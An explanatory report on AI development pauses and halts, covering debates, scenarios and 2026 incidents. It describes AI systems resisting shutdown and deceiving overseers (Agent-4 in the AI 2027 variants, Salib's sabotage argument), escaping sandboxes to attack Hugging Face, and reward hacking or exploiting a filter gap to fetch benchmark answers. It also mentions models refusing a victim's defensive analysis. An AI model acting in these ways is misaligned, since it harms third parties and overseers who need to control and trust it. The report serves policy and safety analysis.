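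The argument's main strength is that wrongly refusing to halt is a far worse mistake than halting needlessly, because it risks extinction. A government that halts needlessly gives up economic, military and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that carry on, but it can resume development later. Some losses would still be permanent, such as the deaths of patients whom better medicine might have saved. MIRI's researchers also concede that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. These drawbacks make a halt harder to justify if the probability of disaster is very small, but they do much less to justify continuing if it is 10%.

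### Would AI systems refuse to build their successors?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, also believes alignment is hard but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that an AI system able to build a more capable one would have the same reason to fear it as people do. He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

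Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The new system starts dismantling the hardware the old one runs on. Giving both systems the goal of making paper clips does not solve the problem if each gets credit only for its own clips, because they then compete for metal. A single shared score would mean that neither could succeed without the other, but their goals could still differ, because AI systems often learn goals slightly different from the ones their trainers reward. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, including the useless ones, before it opened the last chest. In the same way, the first paper clip system might learn to value bending metal, while its successor, trained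 on the same score, learned to value casting it. To prevent this, the first system would have to find its own learned goals among billions of internal numbers and copy them to its successor, which human researchers cannot do either.

Whether an AI system refrains from improving itself would depend on the order in which it gained three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning what it builds. Salib sees the most danger in the three of six possible orders where the system can align its successors before it recognises any risk, because it would then never have a reason to wait. He thinks these are unlikely. Most people can understand the argument that a smarter AI might be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and no one has solved alignment, so AI systems will probably gain the abilities in that order too. If so, they would reach roughly human ability, recognise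 the danger and stop improving themselves until they could do it safely. If alignment turned out to be easier than this, he adds, people would probably solve it soon as well.

People could still keep building better AI without the systems' help. Salib suggests that a few highly capable systems might coordinate, perhaps by letting one another inspect their code, and then obstruct human researchers by corrupting data or producing false leads. The systems would have a further motive, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Salib writes about obstruction rather than persuasion, but persuasion seems safer for such a system, because a developer who caught it sabotaging research would shut it down. Cappelen and colleagues list persuasion by AI as one way a ban could come about, and debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI systems already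 argue well enough to help bring one about.

So far, however, AI systems help build their successors, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes. Salib cited GPT-4's ability to explain the danger as evidence that AI systems would recognize it, but a model can explain an argument without acting on it. He also excludes tools that have no representation of their own goals, and people using such tools could take AI well past human level. A developer whose model refused to help could retrain it or switch to another. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* urges near-future AI systems to refuse, yet it expects companies to try to change the goals of each new generation.

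Refusal might not serve the system's own goals. If its developer is going to replace it anyway, it may do better by helping, because it can then shape its successor. Some improvements would also carry little risk for it. Salib concedes this about faster hardware, though a system that tried to build its own chip factory would probably attract attention. His argument is therefore a better guide to what a free and far-sighted AI system might do than to what a company's model will do when told to write training code.

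Developers could instead build in the refusal deliberately. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could assure other countries that its AI will not be used against them, considers systems that would help create a successor only if it carried the same guarantee. In principle, every later generation would then carry it too. But developers cannot yet reliably steer one system, let alone its successors. They would also have to make the system's goals hard to change, which would make mistakes harder to correct and could lock in a badly chosen or malicious rule.

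### The "Slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, describes developers giving up their best model after discovering that it is misaligned. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its research and eventually builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and secretly works against its makers. Staff find signs of this, and an insider alerts the press. In the "Race" ending, OpenBrain's leaders settle for fixes that do not work, and people lose control. In "Slowdown", an oversight committee of company and government officials takes the warning seriously. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, goes back to weaker models and develops a more transparent one called Safer-1. The American government brings the country's AI projects together and seeks an understanding with China.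 Development restarts from an earlier point with different methods rather than stopping for good.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which presents one author's view rather than the institute's, calls the ending of *AI 2027* a set of "wildly optimistic miracles", though it acknowledges that the scenario did not present the ending as realistic. According to the essay, Agent-4 would know that a committee might shut it down and would prepare for that. Presidents are used to managing people, so they would probably respond to a misaligned system with "we just need better oversight" rather than a different kind of AI. If either country went back to weaker models, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere. The essay also predicts many alarms before then, each ambiguous enough that leaders would learn to ignore them.

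Kokotajlo has since accepted part of this, writing that one flaw of the ending is that "Agent-4 just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. His comment accompanies the scenario with the hospital deaths, which a participant in the MATS research training programme wrote with help from the *AI 2027* team. That scenario changes two main assumptions by giving OpenBrain close American rivals and having Agent-4 resist.

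In this version, Agent-4 expects to be caught and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. After an insider leaks a memo about its behaviour, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment. Agent-4 has already altered its records, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3, so human experts cannot reach a clear verdict. Their report concludes, however, that a misaligned model at this level could probably protect its goals from further training, so its developer, OpenBrain, would have to start again with a new model rather than patch this one. The White House decides it cannot keep running a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

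The order comes too late because copies of Agent-4 are already running elsewhere. It offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it. Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart then help stir up international demands that the United States stop AI development. After a drone strike on a data centre and threats of nuclear war, the main powers sign a treaty that switches off about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The AI systems use persuasion to help bring about this halt for their own ends. They have secretly agreed to divide outer space among themselves, with only a quarter going to the model that serves the United States and its allies. By the end of the year, a speed limit on development has replaced the halt.

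Kokotajlo found this course of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises. The diplomacy is the least believable part. The confused test results are easier to believe, because experts could disagree about a model's aims even if it were far less capable than Agent-4. An official who waited for certainty might never order a shutdown. If the official acted on a balance of probabilities instead, the developer, and perhaps a foreign government, would have grounds to dispute the decision.

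### A fictional pause at Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]* is a fictional news report posted on an online forum on 1 April 2026. In it, Anthropic stops training new models indefinitely but keeps selling its existing ones. The company says only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate for models at this capability level". Anonymous insiders say that the newest model appears to obey its written principles but has other drives, and that the weaker models assigned to monitor it no longer work. Within two days, AI-related shares lose more than $800 billion and a bill to stop data centre construction gains eight new sponsors in Congress. Five countries call for emergency talks, and OpenAI offers jobs to Anthropic's staff.

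One reader objected that Anthropic would never pause the way it does in the story. The company has said for years that it must produce compelling evidence if its models turn out to be very dangerous, so it would pause over a specific finding and expect that finding to frighten other specialists too. A vague announcement would leave everyone guessing at the motive, and in the story a business professor calls the pause a scheme to burden competitors with regulation. Evidence would matter for safety as well as reputation, because a pause by one company removes little danger unless others are persuaded to follow. Choosing what to publish would be difficult, though, because the details might help someone else build the same dangerous system.

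Another reader, Thomas Kwa, sketched a version in which Anthropic tries to patch the problem first. The company finds that its best model is close to being able to cause catastrophic harm on its own, has misaligned goals and evades monitoring, so none of its three grounds for calling the model safe holds. Kwa reads the company's safety policy as requiring it to delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or until its two-month lead over rivals is gone. Anthropic tries the easiest repairs first, then extra monitoring, then retraining. Some of the results are inconclusive because the model can tell when it is being tested. After three weeks, 40% of the staff are working on the problem, and many people want to release one of the doubtful versions.

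In Kwa's account, Anthropic stops only after these repairs have failed. It learns privately that other companies have seen troubling misalignment in their own models, asks outside evaluators to review its evidence, and presents the findings to its competitors. Its chief executive then asks Congress to make every company pause. This route to a halt is more believable than the one in the original story because each step gives other people a reason to act. The halt still depends on rivals admitting to similar problems and on an executive choosing to stop when another month of research might produce a fix.

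The story's author accepted that Anthropic would not pause in the way described. The story was meant to challenge the claim that a pause by one company would achieve nothing, by imagining how the world might react. The author also conceded that the international response came implausibly fast, and put the chance of adequate legislation below 50% even if governments made a serious effort. Another reader suggested giving chief executives a private way to signal that they would discuss a joint pause if others were equally worried. This could save time as well as embarrassment, because in Kwa's version Anthropic has used up half its lead on repairs before it approaches anyone else.

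## When developers stop their own training: triggers, length and restart

The pause in that story was fictional, but OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work more than once during 2026. The interruptions to training lasted weeks rather than months.

### How a company stops itself

The leading developers have published safety policies that name dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and set a threshold for each. If a model reaches a threshold before the matching safeguards are ready, the company promises to wait. People who promoted these policies hoped that fear of embarrassment would make companies build the safeguards in time.

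In August 2026 Senator Sanders wrote to three chief executives to hold them to such promises. His letter, which the blogger Zvi reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause whenever its ability to scale up its models outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at its "critical" threshold until it had strong safeguards.

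*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) was an early proposal for how frontier developers should respond to dangerous capabilities. Developers test their models for these capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses certain work. Once other developers learn of the failure, they pause related work too. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and developers resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. The companies have since adopted much of this procedure, but not the pause by other developers.

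Each company judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This is a cautious test because it does not require proof. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told the White House about the delay, and an official there described the notice as voluntary.

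Staff can also stop a single run without a ruling on thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which look for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

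Developers have restarted paused work in stages. After the July attack described below, OpenAI's engineers reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. They began with safety and alignment research, the work most likely to justify a restart, which they moved to the more secure systems and resumed. Anthropic has set conditions for whole teams. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and paused most new product features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and that most had done so by early summer. Anthropic wrote the criteria and decided which teams had met them.

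### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 and removed the commitment that Sanders later quoted. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published risk reports and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

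RogerDearnaley explained the reasoning behind such a condition in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose a company thinks that advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By the company's own estimate, stopping alone would make the world less safe. But any developer can reach this conclusion if it trusts itself more than its rivals, as most developers probably do. A promise that depends on having a lead is also weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

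Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, thinks each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop, and that recent events were dangerous enough to make stopping alone rational. Zvi did not yet agree, but wrote that he had become much less sure within two weeks. Events in the summer of 2026 give Irving's view limited support. OpenAI's account of its own incident prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic then found incidents of its own and paused some work. But Anthropic was responding to failures in its own models, and neither company stopped because the other had.

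Anthropic's new policy still allows it to pause, and it has done so. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also contains a much broader promise to stop if safe AI came to look impossible. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. With a threshold, staff at least know what to measure, whereas this promise depends on a company's leaders changing their minds about its central purpose.

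### From the Hugging Face attack to Astra's release

The first interventions of the year were small. In February Anthropic saw signs that a model called Mythos Preview was reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes for about a month to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train. Its staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

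OpenAI's larger stop came in July, after its models broke out of their restricted environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code.

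On 18 August the company disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had used the time to attack its own systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers trained smaller models and looked for more evidence of alignment. Altman told the journalist Heath (2026) that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment". Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, but its hacking ability was a second reason for caution.

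OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. At this level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was substantially more capable than OpenAI's previous best model, though only a handful of partners would get its most advanced hacking features.

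OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it. The company had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, and the new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much compute as the model use it covers. Monitoring continues to use this compute after the pause, which may slow research at a developer short of chips more than a two-week pause would.

### Anthropic's paused tests and training environments

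On 30 July Anthropic reported finding three incidents in a testing partner's systems. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers after someone left an internet connection open. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A spokesperson told Axios that these pauses gave the company time to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The main new safeguard was a detector that spots a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person.

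By 31 August both kinds of testing had resumed, as had most of the reinforcement learning. A few environments were still on hold pending manual review or a better detector. Partners who test unreleased models with weakened safeguards now had to agree to rules, such as first asking the model to try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. Anthropic was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did. Its provisional explanation was that the models had explained away signs that the targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

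### The September escape and the shelved model

The events that led OpenAI to stop training again began with a search exercise on 20 September. An agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it wrote code to query other search engines, but these queries failed at first. It guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and downloaded the benchmark's data from the stored web to look for the answer. It also found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups, which turn web addresses into network locations, and used it to reach a public chatbot.

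According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI's safety case had assumed both that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the model's training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume this work only after engineers confirmed that they had closed the gap and the system went through more red-teaming. It decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

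Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI explained its reasons only on 23 October. Its agents had found several ways out of their sandboxes and onto the live internet, and engineers had closed those routes. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for an agent to get online while also hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out other ways of getting online. In an earlier trial review, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not checked the repairs, so OpenAI relied largely on its own tests when it restarted training.

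While training was paused, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. The decision applied only to that model, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to a weekly review by Zvi. The review gave the new model a score of 62 on an index of benchmark results from the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 53 for the original GPT-6 Astra in early September.

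### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's latest delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, pushes the pretraining of its next model back by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, nor had any credible concern that one had occurred.

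Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and over 100 more are due to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Small-scale research continues. In January the company will decide whether its protections are good enough or whether to wait longer. It will also try out a 14-day restriction after training any model that advances the frontier, during which staff may use the model for safety and security research but not for research on making later models more capable.

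Anthropic could have gone ahead, so the delay is not a forced halt as defined here. It is closer to what was originally promised in the safety policies, since Anthropic is waiting until its protections are in place before it trains the model, rather than repairing them after an accident.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's possible hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Wider monitoring, then Astra's release from 3 September |
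| OpenAI's largest run | The same events; signs of misalignment | One planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic, August | Claude models' unauthorised access to real computers | Cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Most work resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without the model involved |
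| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Its planned October release | OpenAI shelved it | GPT-6.2 Astra came out by mid-November |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, by its own account | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic will review the delay in January |

### Does misalignment already force developers to stop?

Misalignment forced a halt in most of these cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that evaded the web filter were pursuing good scores in ways their developers had not intended, and OpenAI interrupted valuable work in response. MTS Live's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* described the August pause as a first in the company's ten-year history. OpenAI had previously held back releases, including GPT-4 for seven months, but had not unilaterally paused training over safety. The two-week pause and the 11 days in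 September together took up about a third of the time between mid-July and 1 October.

The companies mostly resumed after improving containment, without solving the misalignment. Engineers can repair a network filter and test it within days, but nobody knows how to test whether a model is still disposed to get around it. OpenAI asked for more evidence of alignment before restarting its largest run, but restarted it ten days after describing that requirement. If developers had to show that a model was aligned before resuming, their stops could last for years.

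Containment may become harder to repair. According to OpenAI's October account, its agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws. Stronger models will presumably find more of them. Anthropic's experience also suggests that the underlying behaviour will recur. By the spring, the company was producing practice tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To test the effects of such errors, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations, which suggests that its filtering helps. If models get better at escaping and some still learn in training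 to try, stops could become longer and more frequent even without new laws.

So far, the stops have barely delayed more capable AI. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay put back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead over a rival while the field loses almost no time. Research also continues during the delay, and the better methods it produces recover some of the lost time. Amodei accepts that smaller experiments will make up part of the delay, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A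 six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

The less conspicuous 14-day rule might matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over research, the rule would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. These figures come from one uncertain forecasting model, but the comparison makes sense because a late start to pretraining delays only one model, while the waiting period applies to every new model that could speed up research.

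Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted predictable, verifiable limits across frontier companies instead of case-by-case decisions, and thought the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. His criticism fits what happened at OpenAI, which resumed training in August with better monitoring. Within a month, another of its agents had reached the internet.

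### Do pauses serve the companies that announce them?

*Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation republished by EconoTimes, lists several ways leading companies could gain from a slowdown. A slowdown might delay stricter legislation, such as the Sanders–Casar bill. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The companies could focus on earning back what they have spent. They could also use safety as an excuse if their models stopped improving.

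The last suggestion looks less plausible now because the models have kept improving. The others are harder to dismiss, especially as both companies now want common rules for the industry. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it was using fear to get rules written in its favour. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is public.

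Anthropic's delay drew the sharpest version of the charge because the company announced it 11 days after listing its shares on 19 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. It later presented the same delay to the public as evidence of its caution. Meanwhile, it kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more on 9 November.

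But the prospectus also supports Anthropic's account, because a company that makes a false statement to investors risks legal penalties. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and turned to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only a cover for racing ahead. The risk of exposure would deter outright fraud, but it might not stop a company from describing a convenient gap in its schedule as a sacrifice.

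In the fictional version of an Anthropic pause, AI-related shares plunged. After the real announcement, Anthropic's own shares rose, by more than 10% at one point according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. We can infer little about motive from this, because funds that track a major index had to buy the stock that day. The rise does suggest that investors did not see a six-week pause as a serious loss, though an indefinite one would have been different.

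Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. His main example is the Mythos model, which the company held back from February to June. He wrote in October that the delay probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. OpenAI says its September pause also hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard. Neither company has published figures that would let outsiders check these losses, but they are plausible. OpenAI's pauses interrupted the training of its most capable models, and it gave up a planned release.

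A pause can be both sincere and good for business, so looking for a single motive may not help much. It is more useful to ask whether the company would have stopped if stopping had been expensive, and whether it resumed because its models were safer or because its rivals were close. Outside evaluators could judge both questions if they saw the training schedule and the safety results before the company made its decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators roughly the access that employees have, but Zvi reports that in practice they have granted less, partly to protect their trade secrets.

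## When an AI accident changes policy

OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but no government forced it to. Many supporters of a government halt expect it to happen only after a warning shot, an alarming AI event short of catastrophe. Whether such an event leads to a halt depends on the kind of event, whom people blame, and what proposals legislators already have ready.

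### What a warning shot needs

Supporters of a halt have listed eight conditions that an event would have to meet to bring about effective limits on AI development.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people who don't follow AI |
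| Sudden | The harm comes fast enough to stand out from ordinary bad news |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed about AI |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development |
| A ready policy | A worked-out response exists, and well-placed people support it |

Some of these conditions conflict. People usually already expect an event that is likely enough to plan around, and an event severe enough to shock everybody may come too late. The last condition is stricter than it looks because legislators tend to respond to a crisis by passing whatever is ready and seems easy, so a ban may have to wait until milder measures have visibly failed.

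### Pandemics, weapons and attacks on infrastructure

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral and sudden. It is also plausible, because AI systems have already increased the number of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen, and developers' safeguards are imperfect. But AI's role could be hard to prove. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI's help might carry no trace of that help. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with the model, but a company may keep these only when its filters flag them as dangerous, and a filter that failed to block a request might also have failed to flag it. The attacker could also split the work among several accounts and models, or avoid monitored models altogether. Even a company that found the conversations would have reasons not to disclose them.

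Even a proven link might not cause a backlash, because doctors would probably be using AI to fight the outbreak. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) on their book's website, imagine AI companies responding that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build better AI for pandemic defence. Or the companies could say that the attacker got past the model's restrictions only because the model was too stupid to notice, so the next one should be smarter. A severe pandemic could also keep governments busy while AI development carried on almost as before.

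Military AI is already widely used and has caused little backlash. The American armed forces began developing the Maven Smart System, which analyses sensor data and helps find targets, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Image-recognition models made targeting about ten times faster, and language models made it another five times faster. Much of this is secret, and it came in small steps, so no single event has shocked the public. The officers who see it think it works, and they would want to move faster if a rival's tools became as good.

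Footage of an armed robot confronting a person would make a stronger impression. Ukraine reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and in April its forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. But its general staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, and people who see machines destroyed in place of soldiers may want their own army to use them. Robots suppressing a protest in a wealthy democracy would be more shocking, but many people would still blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the companies that train frontier models.

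*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, also suggests that the backlash to a military AI accident would be weak. People were fairly open to military AI, though more critical of weapons that kill without human control, and their views largely followed their opinion of AI in general. An accident might therefore create little new opposition to AI, but it could strengthen existing opposition.

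An attack on infrastructure is probably the likeliest of these disasters, since hackers have carried out several without AI. How much people notice an attack depends mostly on how much it disrupts their day. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol.

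AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system directed the attacker to the network that runs the equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Investigators can often recognise an AI agent by its speed, so a cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI than a pandemic would. But people are used to reading about cyberattacks, and if a hostile state were responsible, it would get most of the blame.

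The obvious response to AI attacks is to use AI for defence. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on AI, calling for faster development of defensive AI tools, their use in banks, hospitals and utilities, and security standards for AI agents. Support for this approach could fall if attacks kept succeeding, because people who had lost water or power several times might stop believing that better defences were coming.

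### How the Hugging Face attack measures up

The Hugging Face attack met more of the conditions than earlier incidents had. It came early enough for governments to act on it, and it was easy to attribute because OpenAI itself announced what its models had done. Researchers had predicted something like it, but many officials had not taken them seriously. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the UK AI Security Institute, said that until recently people had often dismissed misalignment as science fiction (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

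*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on AI policy, describes several incidents that could have alerted officials to the risks of AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Over the following winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages. The Chinese operation led to one congressional hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. The other two incidents drew little reaction from policymakers.

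The essay's explanation is that the Hugging Face attack made a better story and that the company responsible stressed its importance. Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document, and the details of the Mexican attack came from lesser-known security firms. This is plausible, but the events also differed in substance. A human criminal directed the Mexican attack, and the Mythos escape had no obvious victim, whereas the Hugging Face attack, which became public in July 2026, had a victim but no human attacker.

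The attack was less visceral because it did not cut off anyone's electricity or medical care. Some people also doubted OpenAI's account. Kahn and Forlini note that a company's warnings about its own models can also serve as advertising, since a model that can hack a company sounds powerful. Jake Williams, a security researcher, strongly suspected that OpenAI had simply failed to control its test. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general made a similar accusation on 3 August, writing that the company had lacked reasonable controls. If one careless company is at fault, the natural remedy is to make that company more careful.

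Even Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, did not call for less AI. Its staff asked American models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the requests looked too much like hacking, so the staff used a Chinese model that they could run on their own servers. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, concluded that "defenders need the same capabilities" as attackers, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Altman was in Washington to press for a quick rollout of its latest model.

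In a poll published on 8 October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults in a September survey wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Neither poll shows how much the attack contributed to these views. People were also worried about their jobs, and Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace a few days before the September survey.

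Legislators had policies ready, but most were much milder than a halt. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems, according to The Western Journal's *Concerns Mount as Powerful AI Model Commits Autonomous Hack*. Senator Sanders went further and asked for a pause in an August letter, as Orlando Advocate's *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify* reports. In September, ten House members from both parties described the recent incidents as "warning shots". They asked for laws on oversight, security and transparency, and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that had already come out of committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

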